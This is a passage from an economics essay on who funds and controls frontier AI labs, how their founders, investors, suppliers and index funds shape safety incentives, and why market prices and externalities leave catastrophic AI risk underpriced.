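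The same model gives a reason to worry about founder control. Suppose a precaution costs a $1 trillion company $1 billion. A shareholder with $10,000 invested loses $10, but a founder who owns a tenth of the company loses $100 million. If both care equally about strangers, the founder is much more likely to refuse the precaution. Broccardo and colleagues suggest that founders who expect shareholders to demand costly precautions may create special shares to prevent this.

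Founder control therefore makes AI safer only if the founders are more cautious than the investors they can outvote. Anthropic's founders may well be, since its chief executive has called for the whole industry to slow down and few investors have. But the founders could already outvote any shareholder who opposed a slowdown, and the company still says it won't slow down alone. Rivals, customers and computing contracts seem to be bigger obstacles to slowing down than shareholders are. At Alphabet and Meta, the founders have almost certainly voted against every AI proposal on the 2026 ballots.

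An investor who trusts a company's founders can buy its shares. If the founders later become less cautious, she can't remove them, and selling would pass her shares to someone else.

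## Who supplies the capital and what they have asked for

A company that has promised a lab tens of billions of dollars is hard to replace, especially if it also supplies the chips. Large investors could therefore influence a lab even without votes, by setting conditions before they pay or by withholding the next payment. An individual who sells Alphabet shares has much less influence, because plenty of other people will buy them.

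### The main suppliers of money and computing power

| Lab | Supplier | Money | Stake | Also supplies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Microsoft | About $13 billion promised by 2025 | About 27% in October 2025 | Cloud computing |
| OpenAI | SoftBank | $64.6 billion | 13% | |
| OpenAI | Amazon | $50 billion promised, $15 billion of it at first | Not public | Cloud computing and chips |
| OpenAI | Nvidia | $30 billion promised | Not public | Chips |
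| Anthropic | Amazon | $13 billion, with up to $20 billion more promised | 14.7% | Cloud computing and chips |
| Anthropic | Google | About $22 billion | 13.7% | Cloud computing and chips |
| Anthropic | Nvidia | $10 billion in November 2026 | Not public | Chips |
| xAI | Humain | $3 billion | Minority stake, due to become SpaceX shares | |

The SoftBank figures come from CNA's *SoftBank completes final phase of $30 billion investment in OpenAI*. The figures for Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic come from Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026). *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (Pritchard, 2026) gives Microsoft's stake just after OpenAI restructured, and later share sales have probably reduced it. Amazon could own 23.8% of Anthropic if it converted all its notes, which are loans it can exchange for shares. Some notes convert at about $2.09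 a share, a fortieth of the price the public paid in November, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026).

Investment funds supply much of the rest. OpenAI's backers include the venture firms Sequoia and Thrive, Singapore's state investor Temasek and Abu Dhabi's MGX, according to The Paypers. In November 2026 OpenAI raised another $11 billion in a round that included a group of investors from the United Arab Emirates, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). The investment firm ICONIQ has reportedly put $6 billion into Anthropic, and GIC, another Singaporean state fund, has reportedly put in $4.5 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*.

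The Saudi AI company Humain has invested in xAI, but most of xAI's money now comes through its owner, SpaceX, which raised about $85.7 billion in its June 2026 share listing, according to Walter, Kurschat and Stephan (2026) in *Anthropic-IPO*. SpaceX also earns money from xAI's competitor Anthropic. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic expects to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month for computing once all the promised capacity arrives, slightly more than Humain's whole investment.

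In *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, Siegler (2026) regards the technology companies' stakes in AI labs as hedges on their own AI work. If businesses choose Claude over Google's Gemini, for example, Google loses customers but its Anthropic shares gain value. With this hedge, Google cares less about which lab wins but still profits if the whole industry grows quickly.

### When the investor is also the supplier

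In circular financing, an investor gives a company money and the company spends some of it on the investor's products. In April 2026 Amazon invested $5 billion in Anthropic and promised up to $20 billion more if Anthropic met commercial milestones, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. Anthropic in turn agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036.

That is an average of $11 billion a year, and at that rate Amazon would get its first $5 billion back in under six months. Amazon counts these payments as cloud revenue. If the extra computing helps Anthropic grow, new investors pay more for its shares, which raises the value of Amazon's stake. In the first quarter of 2026, just before this deal, Amazon booked $16.8 billion of pre-tax gains on its earlier investments in Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026). Of this, $12.3 billion came from revaluing its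 holdings after Anthropic raised money from other investors.

This deal seems to exaggerate demand for AI less than critics of such deals fear. Even if Amazon pays the full $25 billion, Anthropic must find at least $85 billion of the $110 billion elsewhere, and it has many paying customers. But the deal does affect what Amazon wants from Anthropic. An investor who only owned shares might accept a slower release if it made the company more valuable in ten years. Amazon also sells computing, which gives it another reason to want Anthropic to train and serve as many models as possible.

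Other suppliers have similar reasons. am730's *OpenAI一年收入241億美元 佔微軟AI業務收入七成* reports that Microsoft received $24.1 billion from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, including a share of OpenAI's revenue, and that Bloomberg estimated this was about 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue. The chipmaker Broadcom bought Anthropic shares in November. It also guarantees $29 billion of debt for an entity that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic, according to capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

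### Why a few investors matter so much

OpenAI raised $122 billion in the round that closed in March 2026. Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank promised $110 billion of it, and individuals who invested through banks supplied a little over $3 billion. Those individuals would have needed to invest almost eighteen times as much to replace Amazon. The Information pointed out that the $122 billion consisted of commitments rather than cash. Much of it was to arrive later, so the three large investors kept some leverage after signing.

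Money from a pension fund couldn't fully replace Amazon's, because a lab also needs chips and data centres that few companies can supply. Anthropic's agreements in 2026 included up to five gigawatts of capacity from Amazon and another five from Google and Broadcom, according to an Anthropic announcement on GIC's website. Berk and van Binsbergen's argument that someone else will step in when an investor withdraws is weaker for these suppliers than for ordinary shareholders. It still partly holds, because cloud companies compete for labs' business and Anthropic also rented computers from SpaceX.

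Index funds are another large source of demand for Anthropic's shares because they have to buy whatever enters their index. Anthropic is due to join the Nasdaq-100 on 21 December 2026, and products with more than $800 billion in assets track that index, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Enter Nasdaq-100 Alongside December Reconstitution* (2026).

Intropic, a firm that analyses index changes, estimates that by the end of the year index trackers will buy up to 30% of the shares Anthropic offered, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). At 30%, they would buy about 294 million of the 980 million shares, worth $24 billion at the offer price. Estimates for trackers of the Nasdaq-100 alone are much lower, at about $12.7 billion from JPMorgan, according to Dagens PS's *Börsjättarna måste köpa Anthropic*, and roughly $4.6 billion from Bloomberg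 Intelligence, according to Faisal (2026) in *Anthropic Joins the Nasdaq-100*. The share bought by all index trackers could easily be well below 30%.

Index funds buy Anthropic's shares without judging the company. Suppose a $10 billion fund tracks an index in which Anthropic makes up 1%. The fund buys $100 million of Anthropic's shares, and it would buy the same amount if Anthropic had just doubled its safety testing or abolished it. If bad news then cuts the share price by 20%, the holding shrinks to $80 million, but the manager doesn't sell. The fund's clients may have chosen it for its low fees without thinking about AI.

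The index's owner does choose the rules. Nasdaq changed its rules to admit large new companies faster, partly because it competes with the New York Stock Exchange for listings, according to Dagens PS. That is a sensible commercial reason, but it is unrelated to how anyone wants AI to develop.

### Conditions on the money

Investors who can choose have mostly asked for better terms. About $35 billion of Amazon's promised investment in OpenAI depends on OpenAI either listing its shares or reaching a technological milestone, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). Heise online's *Record Funding* identifies the milestone as artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. The condition gives OpenAI a reason to develop AI faster, although it could also get the money by listing its shares.

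OpenAI's investors also pushed back in autumn 2026. The company had wanted to raise at least $30 billion at a $1.4 trillion valuation, but lowered its targets to $20 billion and $1.25 trillion. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation*, drawing on Financial Times reports, describes complaints about the valuation and unclear revenue figures, but none about the safety of OpenAI's research. So large investors can change a lab's plans, at least when they think the price is too high.

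Some investors care about AI's dangers. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds research on catastrophic risks, led Anthropic's $124 million round in 2021. That was less than 0.1% of the $141.1 billion Anthropic had raised by September 2026, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre*. The early money probably mattered more than its size suggests, because it helped people worried about safety start the lab. But it gave Tallinn little power over what Anthropic did once the company needed a thousand times as much money.

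### Bringing back Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft had promised the company about $13 billion but had no seat on the board.

Some of the pressure that followed was public. Vinod Khosla, whose venture firm had backed OpenAI early, wrote that the firm wanted Altman back. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, offered jobs to Altman and his colleagues and said in interviews that OpenAI's governance had to change. Reports that Thrive and other investors were pressing the board to reinstate Altman relied on unnamed sources, as did a Reuters report that some investors were considering a lawsuit.

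Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. The investors had no legal power to force this. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Nadella's offer made the threat credible. The dismissal had also put at risk a planned sale of many employees' shares to investors led by Thrive, so their financial interest is hard to separate from their loyalty to Altman.

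The crisis showed that investors and staff together could defeat a board whose legal duty was to OpenAI's mission rather than to profit. But it is weak evidence that investors overrode a decision about safety. According to OpenAI's summary of an outside review by the law firm WilmerHale, the board acted because of a breakdown in trust, not concerns about product safety or the pace of development.

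### OpenAI's restructuring

Investors' demands were clearer in OpenAI's restructuring. OpenAI had capped the profits investors could earn and left a nonprofit in control. In spring 2025 SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion, but warned in its announcement that the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. According to press reports citing unnamed sources, investors in OpenAI's $6.6 billion round in October 2024 could ask for their money back if the company didn't convert within two years.

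OpenAI also had to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based, because they supervise charities' assets. It had planned to end the nonprofit's control, but dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with both offices.

Under OpenAI's final deal in October 2025, investors got ordinary shares with no cap on their profits. OpenAI also committed to buy another $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft. OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company and kept the power to appoint the company's directors.

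The attorneys general agreed not to object, and obtained several commitments on safety:

- On safety and security matters, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits.
- A safety committee of the Foundation can stop the release of a model.
- The committee's chair sits on the Foundation's board but not on the company's.

SoftBank's deadline very likely helped to get the restructuring done in 2025. Two public officials, not investors, used their legal powers to secure the safety commitments. These commitments may prove weaker than they look, because the Foundation also gains when OpenAI grows. The Foundation's shares and rights to shares were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

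### Anthropic's investors and the Pentagon

Much less is known about what Anthropic's investors wanted when the company refused the Pentagon's terms in February 2026. Reuters reported the following month, citing unnamed people, that some investors were pushing to calm the dispute. They could have wanted anything from softer language to giving up the restrictions on weapons and surveillance. In public, Microsoft, which had also agreed to invest in Anthropic, filed a brief asking a court to temporarily halt the Pentagon's designation of the company as a supply-chain risk.

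The dispute didn't stop Anthropic from raising $65 billion in May 2026 at a valuation of around $965 billion, up from $380 billion in February. A federal court ruled in August that the designation was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Investors were evidently willing to fund a lab that had turned down an important customer on principle, but its revenue was growing so fast that they may have thought the Pentagon's business was too small to matter.

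### Investors who own the whole market

A more hopeful argument concerns investors such as big pension and index funds, which own a little of nearly every large company. James Hawley and Andrew Williams called them universal owners in *The Rise of Fiduciary Capitalism* (2000). A universal owner may own shares in both a factory that pollutes a river and the fishery downstream, so it has a financial reason to want less pollution. By the same logic, it should want AI labs to avoid accidents that would damage its other companies.

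Suppose all listed companies are together worth $100 trillion, including a lab worth $2 trillion, and a fund owns 1% of each. Suppose also that a disaster would destroy 20% of every other company's value, and that a period of extra testing would make it half a percentage point less likely but reduce the lab's value by $40 billion. The testing would be worth $98 billion to the other companies. The fund would lose $400 million on the lab and gain an expected $980 million on everything else, so it should support the testing, while someone who owned only the lab would oppose it.

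The argument depends on four assumptions: that harm from AI lowers the value of the fund's other holdings, that caution saves those holdings more than it costs them, that fund managers have good reason to press for caution, and that labs have to listen to them.

Some harms, such as a cyberattack on banks, would affect universal owners quite directly. Others would affect them much less, because they own companies, not people's health, privacy or freedom. If AI replaced workers and the saved wages became profits, their portfolios could even gain value.

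The assumption about costs is weaker still, because the same companies that would suffer from a disaster expect to profit from AI. If the testing also delayed useful AI and so reduced the other companies' value by 0.1%, they would lose $98 billion, cancelling their entire gain and leaving the fund $400 million worse off. Large index funds also own Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia, which supply much of the labs' computing. Nobody can confidently measure a small change in the chance of a disaster, whereas next year's lost sales are comparatively easy to estimate.

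Even if caution paid, a fund manager would get little of the benefit. In the original example, the fund gains $580 million overall, but a manager charging 0.05% a year would earn only an extra $290,000 a year, and rival funds with the same holdings would benefit without doing the work. Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst make this criticism of index funds in *Index Funds and the Future of Corporate Governance* (2019). Roberto Tallarita adds, in *The Limits of Portfolio Primacy* (2023), that a manager usually runs many funds whose clients have different interests. Pressing for caution might help clients in a broad fund but hurt those in a technology fund.

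Fund managers have sometimes acted on such concerns anyway. Many joined Climate Action 100+, a coalition that presses large polluters to cut emissions. But in 2024, while Republican politicians were attacking such efforts, the fund businesses of JPMorgan and State Street left the coalition and BlackRock reduced its involvement. A campaign to slow AI would probably face at least as much opposition, since governments increasingly treat AI as a matter of national power.

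Universal owners also have little control over the labs. OpenAI isn't listed, so index funds own none of its shares directly. Anthropic's founders can outvote everyone else, and JPMorgan expects the company's weight in the Nasdaq-100 to be limited because relatively few of its shares trade freely. A fund with a small holding loses less when Anthropic is cautious, so it has more reason to ask for caution, but Anthropic has less reason to listen.

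## Costs that no buyer pays for

A fund that owns part of every company has some reason to count the damage one company does to the others. Labs and their customers have much less reason to do so. But the completeness premise holds only if the prices they act on include the costs to everyone affected. The standard economic account of what happens when prices leave out some costs applies to AI with little change.

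### How much care a firm takes

Suppose a lab is deciding how long to test a model. Let x be the amount of testing, C′(x) the cost of a little more, B′(x) what the lab gains from it (for example, by losing fewer customers), and E′(x) the harm it spares people outside the sale. A lab that maximises profit tests until its own marginal gain equals its marginal cost:

B′(x) = C′(x)

Society also counts the harm to others, so it would want the lab to continue until:

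B′(x) + E′(x) = C′(x)

If each week of testing costs a lab $10 million, and week x saves the lab $40 million ÷ x and outsiders $80 million ÷ x, the lab stops after four weeks because the fifth would save it only $8 million. But the twelfth week would still save the lab and outsiders a combined $10 million, enough to cover its cost, so the lab stops eight weeks too early.

The result concerns the next week of testing, not the total harm a product could do. Buyers' self-interest sometimes protects outsiders too. Askell and colleagues mention Volkswagen's 2018 recall of more than 8,000 cars with a possible brake fault, which endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as the people inside. Drivers want good brakes for their own safety, but they have much less reason to pay for a softer bonnet that protects only pedestrians.

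### A precaution that nobody buys

A precaution that costs $1 billion and cuts the chance of a $50 trillion catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points has an expected benefit of $5 billion, five times its cost. The economist Charles Jones notes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) that American agencies value a life at around $10 million when they set safety rules. At that value, a $50 trillion catastrophe is equivalent to about five million American deaths.

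| Who might pay | Cost | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| A lab worth $1.3 trillion | $1 billion | $130 million |
| Each of 100 million buyers, sharing the cost | $10 | $0.63 |
| Each of 8 billion people, sharing the cost | $0.13 | $0.63 |

The lab's owners can lose no more than the $1.3 trillion the lab is worth, so a $50 trillion catastrophe is no worse for them as owners than a $1.3 trillion one. Askell and colleagues warn that companies may give too little weight to extreme risks for this reason. The precaution is worth $130 million to the owners, so the lab would buy it if it cost $100 million, but at $1 billion the lab would lose $870 million by buying it.

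Passing the cost on to customers doesn't help. The 100 million buyers would have to pay the full cost of the precaution, though they make up just over 1% of the people it protects. A rival that skipped the precaution could charge each of them $10 less. Everyone in the world would gain if each person paid 13 cents, but no market collects that payment.

### What generous buyers would do

Buyers may also care about other people. Each $10 pays for $50 of expected benefit, nearly all of it to strangers. Suppose a buyer's $10 paid for its share of the precaution regardless of what others did. She would then pay if she valued a stranger's dollar at 20 cents or more. Some people are probably that generous, but that doesn't solve the whole problem.

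With most precautions, each extra dollar prevents less harm than the one before. Our buyer stops contributing once an extra dollar prevents less than $5 of harm, although society would gain from more spending until an extra dollar prevented only $1. She wants the harm prevented, whoever pays for it, so every dollar that someone else contributes gives her less reason to add her own. This is free riding, and it affects generous people as well as selfish ones.

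If a precaution costs $1 billion and is all or nothing, one buyer's $10 achieves nothing unless it happens to complete the total. A lab could take $10 pledges and charge people only once 100 million had signed up. That would remove the fear of wasting money, but each person could still hope that enough others would sign up. Buyers would also have to trust the lab to take the precaution, since they usually can't check.

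As with shareholders, buyers would need far less generosity to support a binding vote. If a majority could make all 100 million buyers pay, each would lose about $9.37 and other people would gain about $4 billion. A buyer would therefore vote yes if she valued a million dollars of benefit to strangers at at least a quarter of a cent.

Jones's calculation of what a country should spend on reducing AI's existential risk shows the same gap between acting together and acting alone. In his rough version, the ratio of spending on safety to spending on consumption should be:

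effectiveness × risk × value of life = 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

Suppose that if everyone spent 1% more on safety, the risk of extinction would fall by 0.01% of its current level, and that a life is worth 180 years of a person's consumption. If everyone contributed, an average American would then spend about $1,000 a year on safety, without counting future generations. But someone acting alone in a country of 300 million has about one 300-millionth of the effect, so by the same calculation she would spend well under a cent.

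### Which harms fall on the buyer

Protection against a global catastrophe is harder to sell than protection against almost any other harm. The table lists harms in order, from the one that falls most heavily on the buyer to those the buyer may profit from.

| Harm | Who bears most of it | Buyer's reason to pay for prevention |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty output | The buyer, and sometimes the buyer's clients | Strong |
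| Higher electricity prices | Other users of the same grid | Very weak |
| Catastrophe | Everyone, including people not yet born | Very weak |
| Job loss | Workers the buyer no longer needs | None, if the buyer saves their wages |
| Fraud | The victim | None, if the buyer is the fraudster |

Fraud is a worse problem than a harm that the price merely leaves out, because fraudsters will pay more for a model with weaker safeguards. So will people who make sexual images of others without their consent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses such images to illustrate market failure.

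An economist could object that electricity prices and job losses don't belong in the table. When data centres push up the price of power, households lose but power companies gain, and the higher price reflects the scarcity of power. When AI replaces a worker, her employer or its customers gain what she loses in wages. Economists call these effects pecuniary externalities. In a competitive market, they transfer money from some people to others without making the economy as a whole poorer.

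I think the objection is mostly right, but prices do leave out some of the cost. A utility may spread the cost of a data centre's new power line over all its customers, and taxpayers may support a laid-off worker whose health suffers. These costs count against completeness. The rest is about who gains and who loses, which matters more for the representation premise.

### Why business customers pay for safer models

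Faulty output is the cost that markets have the best chance of reducing. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that provides a language model to competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers' questions. If an agency's chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency is fined or its reputation suffers, but the provider pays nothing directly.

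The provider first decides how much safety training to do. Each agency then negotiates a fee, adds any safety training it wants using its own data, and competes for customers. An agency's cost per sale, before the fee, is:

c = a + b / n^β

Here n is the amount of safety training data, adjusted for its relevance to the agency's work. The cost with a perfectly trained model is a. The size of the avoidable accident costs depends on b, and β sets how quickly more data reduces them. If β is 1, doubling the data halves the avoidable costs.

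Agencies pay for safety for the same reason they would pay for a cheaper office. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can expand and take customers from its rivals. It doesn't count what the rivals lose, and so it invests more in safety than would maximise the agencies' and provider's combined profit. According to Tsoy's formulas, an agency's gain from cutting its own costs exceeds the industry's gain by a factor of:

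(2 + γ(m − 2)) / (2 − γ)

The number of agencies is m, and γ measures how similar their services are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With five agencies and a γ of 0.8, the factor is about 3.7. If β is 1 and the agencies do some of their own training, they use nearly twice as much safety data as would maximise their joint profit.

More competition doesn't always increase safety, though. An agency with more rivals sells less, so it gains less from making each sale cheaper. Under the same assumptions, going from two agencies to five reduces the safety data behind each agency's model by about 20%, unless the provider makes up the difference.

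The provider may invest too little because it profits from safety only through higher fees. By the time the agencies negotiate, the provider has already done the training, so they don't have to pay for its full benefit. Suppose extra training would cost $10 million and save five agencies $4 million each. If the provider can capture only 40% of the savings, it would earn only $8 million, so it skips the training, although the agencies would have gained by paying the $10 million between them. Tsoy also finds that providers invest more when they charge a flat subscription than when they charge for usage. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from usage charges.

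Tsoy's theoretical paper leaves out catastrophes to focus on smaller errors that more training data can reduce. It covers harm to consumers only in an appendix. The model does not include the use of AI to defraud strangers or job losses caused by AI.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is more pessimistic because it considers the harms that Tsoy leaves out. It argues that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. It also warns that a company that invests heavily in reducing risk may lose ground to faster rivals, whereas in Tsoy's model, competition gives businesses a reason to invest. The two accounts are compatible because Tsoy's businesses compete to use AI and pay for its mistakes, while labs compete to build AI and have to spend time as well as money on safety.

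### How one lab's speed affects the others

Suppose two labs plan to release a model in December after three months of testing, and then one moves its release to October. The other must now cut its testing to one month or release two months after its rival. If it cuts the testing, the public bears the extra risk, and the first lab doesn't compensate anyone for it. This is the racing externality, in which one lab's faster schedule makes it harder for its rivals to maintain safety without falling behind.

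*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs as AI progresses from automating AI engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to use for making its models more capable. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three stand to gain, so each bears only part of the danger its own speed creates. Finishing early also improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize.

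In Gan's main scenario, three racing labs finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that set the best pace for the three together, they would take 69 months, with a 4.1% chance of catastrophe. These numbers are not forecasts, because Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then makes the prize attractive enough for the labs to choose that pace. The results describe what would follow if real labs raced this hard, and are not evidence that they do.

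The externality's share of the extra risk from racing depends on these assumptions. Gan removes the prize and the externality in both possible orders and averages the results. By this measure, the externality's share is about 35% when the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, and 56% when that chance is 25%. The prize accounts for the rest.

One careful lab achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow only part of the way. Gan also considers a case in which every lab publishes its discoveries immediately. No lab could get ahead, and each would bear all the danger its research added, so the labs would slow as much as they would under a common rule. But real labs publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals could use whatever those labs published.

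Even Gan's common rule counts only what the labs stand to lose. If it also counted the public's losses from a catastrophe, the best pace might be slower still, but counting the public's gains from better AI would favor a faster one.

Competition could even lead labs to build something they would rather nobody built. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that once a market passes a critical size, firms race towards artificial general intelligence even though reaching it has a negative expected value for them. Askell and colleagues explain that this might happen if a company thinks its own system would be worse than no system at all, but builds it anyway because it expects a rival's to be worse.

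There is a little experimental evidence on how people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. They chose the unsafe option more often after their opponent had done so, and tended to choose it more when they were behind.

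The researchers found these patterns in exploratory analysis, after the data did not support their preregistered hypotheses. The unsafe option also endangered only the player who chose it, so the experiment tested the effect of competition, not indifference to outsiders. In practice, the pressure to race may be weaker if latecomers can copy the leader cheaply. Askell and colleagues cite research suggesting that arriving late is often the better strategy.

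### Could the people affected bargain?

In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), the economist Ronald Coase argued that the people involved in an externality can sometimes settle it themselves. Suppose a data centre's noise costs its only neighbour $50,000, and a wall to block it would cost $20,000. The wall gets built whichever of them has the legal right. The data centre pays for it if the neighbour has a right to quiet, and the neighbour pays if the data centre has a right to make noise.

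This works if the parties know their rights, can negotiate cheaply, understand the harm and can enforce the deal. Coase stressed that negotiation is often costly. Funding the $1 billion precaution this way would mean collecting about 13 cents from each of 8 billion people, and the card fee on each payment could easily be higher than that. Anyone who refused to pay would still get the protection.

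The other conditions fail too. No law clearly settles whether a lab may impose a 0.01% risk on the world or whether the public may forbid it. If labs had the right to impose such risks, they could threaten to take them in order to be paid not to. If the public had the right to forbid them, a lab would have to buy the consent of billions of people, any one of whom could hold out for more money. People not yet born can't negotiate, and outsiders could rarely tell whether a lab had kept its promise.

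Coase's argument is stronger when only a few parties are involved. A bank can negotiate with a lab over the security of its own data. A few labs could also agree to slow development, though they would have to verify one another's compliance and avoid breaking competition law. But labs that bargained only with one another would have no reason to take the public's losses into account.

In Tsoy's model, even a few businesses with the same provider fail to agree on safety training that would benefit them all, partly because the model assumes that each negotiates alone. A trade association might do better. A government can bargain on behalf of millions of citizens, but it does so through political authority rather than the market.

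### Benefits that nobody pays for

AI may also help people who never buy it. If a lab's model helps to find a cure, patients and other researchers may gain far more than the lab earns. The argument that labs take too little care would then also imply that they develop AI too slowly. Society should subtract the benefits lost to delay from E′(x). If those benefits are large enough, the lab may already be testing for too long.

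In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Jones asked how large a one-time risk of extinction people should accept for growth of 10% a year. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) summarises the paper's conclusion that growth is worth the risk only if the value of extra wealth falls unusually slowly as people get richer, or if they expect AI to lengthen their lives a great deal.

A simplified calculation shows why. Jones's later paper values 40 remaining years of life at 180 years' consumption, so a year of life is worth about 4.5 times what a person consumes in it. Let c be consumption relative to today. If every doubling of wealth is equally welcome, a year is worth 4.5 + ln(c). If wealth matters less and less as people get richer, it might be worth 5.5 − 1/c, which never exceeds 5.5. A purely selfish person would then accept these risks of death:

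| What AI offers | Every doubling equally welcome | Wealth matters less and less |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times today's consumption | 34% | 17% |
| A thousand times today's consumption | 61% | 18% |
| Ten times today's consumption and twice as many remaining years | 67% | 58% |

The percentages overstate how much risk AI justifies, because they compare sudden riches with no growth and ignore future generations. But they show what the disagreement is about. In the right-hand column, going from ten times today's consumption to a thousand times justifies almost no extra risk, because people already have nearly all the benefit that money can bring them. Extra years of life justify much more risk.

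Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider humanity as a whole and reach a more cautious conclusion. They find that if nobody can eliminate the risk of extinction, it may be better not to develop transformative AI, meaning AI that could do all economically valuable work better than people. The result changes only if they assume that the value of extra wealth has no upper limit. Even then, they think society should pay a great deal to reduce the risk.

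Jones's later work supports the view that society can accept a large risk for the sake of growth and still pay to reduce it. Assuming that AI will arrive anyway, he finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing its existential risk is worthwhile in most of his scenarios, and the average across his simulations is above 8%. The exceptions are scenarios in which the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it.

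The $1 billion precaution is worth buying however great AI's benefits are, as long as it costs only money. If it also delays AI, it may not be. Suppose AI will raise world output by $1 trillion a year, or about $2.7 billion a day. A two-day delay would cost about $5.5 billion, more than the precaution's $4 billion net gain without delay. But a precaution that cut the risk by a full percentage point would prevent $500 billion of expected harm, enough to justify a delay of about six months.

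Delay could also increase the danger. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result that faster development can lower the total risk when staying at the current level of technology is also unsafe. In Gan's own model of the race, slowing down helps only if safety research progresses enough in the extra time to outweigh the longer exposure to dangerous models.

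A lab deciding when to release a model has little reason to make these calculations for the whole world, because it would earn only part of the $1 trillion and could lose at most its own value in a catastrophe. The benefits and harms that fall on others might happen to cancel out, but subscription prices don't ensure that they do.

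## What market prices say about AI's risks

Even if prices leave out much of the harm AI could do, society might still learn from them where AI is heading. Many investors study the technology closely and lose money when they misjudge it. If they thought AI was about to make everyone rich, or to kill everyone, some price would presumably reflect it, and governments could act on that information even if markets didn't.

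### Knowledge that no one person has

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek gave the classic account of how prices convey information. In his example, when tin runs short, its price rises and its users cut back without needing to know why. Customers do the same when computing capacity runs short and its price rises. Hayek thought no central planner could coordinate people as well, because much useful knowledge concerns a particular time and place, and only the people there have it.

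Financial markets sometimes gather such knowledge very well. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish give an example in a 2023 essay. After the United States announced hydrogen bomb tests in 1954, lithium producers' share prices rose by 461%, while those of companies producing other metals the bomb might have used stayed flat. The government had said nothing about lithium, but the economist Armen Alchian correctly inferred from the share prices that the bomb used it. His employer, the research institute RAND, suppressed his paper.

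Hayek's mechanism works only if someone can profit from being right. An investor who guessed the role of lithium could buy the shares cheaply and sell them later, and purchases like hers would push the price up. To profit from an AI risk in the same way, she would have to know about the risk, be free to trade on it, and collect her money while she could still spend it.

A lab's own staff know the most about its risks. If a researcher at Anthropic sees a model behave dangerously in a test, American law generally forbids her to sell her shares because of it until the company makes the result public. There are good reasons for this rule, but it keeps some of the best information out of the share price.

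Strauss and O'Reilly (2025) complained in *Govern AI Like a Market, Not a Messiah* that nobody could properly judge where capital was going, because the leading AI companies were private and listed companies disclosed only platitudes. They want American regulators to define which AI incidents a company must report promptly, such as systemic failures of a model or important changes to its safeguards. Anthropic now has to publish regular reports because it is listed, but OpenAI doesn't have to.

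### Why expectations about AI should affect interest rates

The most developed attempt to infer investors' forecasts of AI from prices uses interest rates. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, consider AI that either raises economic growth to 30% a year or causes human extinction. Both prospects make saving less attractive. Someone who expects to be rich in ten years would rather spend money now, while she is poorer, and someone who expects everyone to be dead by then has no reason to save. When people want to save less, borrowers have to offer higher interest rates to get loans.

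In the simplest version of the theory, the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) is roughly:

r = i + d + s × g

Here i is impatience, or how much people prefer spending now to spending later, d is the annual risk of death, and g is the growth of consumption per person. The last term, s, measures how strongly people want to keep their consumption even over time. If i is 1% and s is 1, the formula gives:

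| What people expect | Risk of death (d) | Growth (g) | Real interest rate (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary growth | 0% | 1% | 2% |
| Explosive growth | 0% | 30% | 31% |
| Ordinary growth with a serious risk of extinction | 10% | 1% | 12% |

Real rates were far below the last two figures. The rate on 30-year US government bonds was 1.6% at the end of 2022, and no real rate in the essay's data had ever exceeded 5%.

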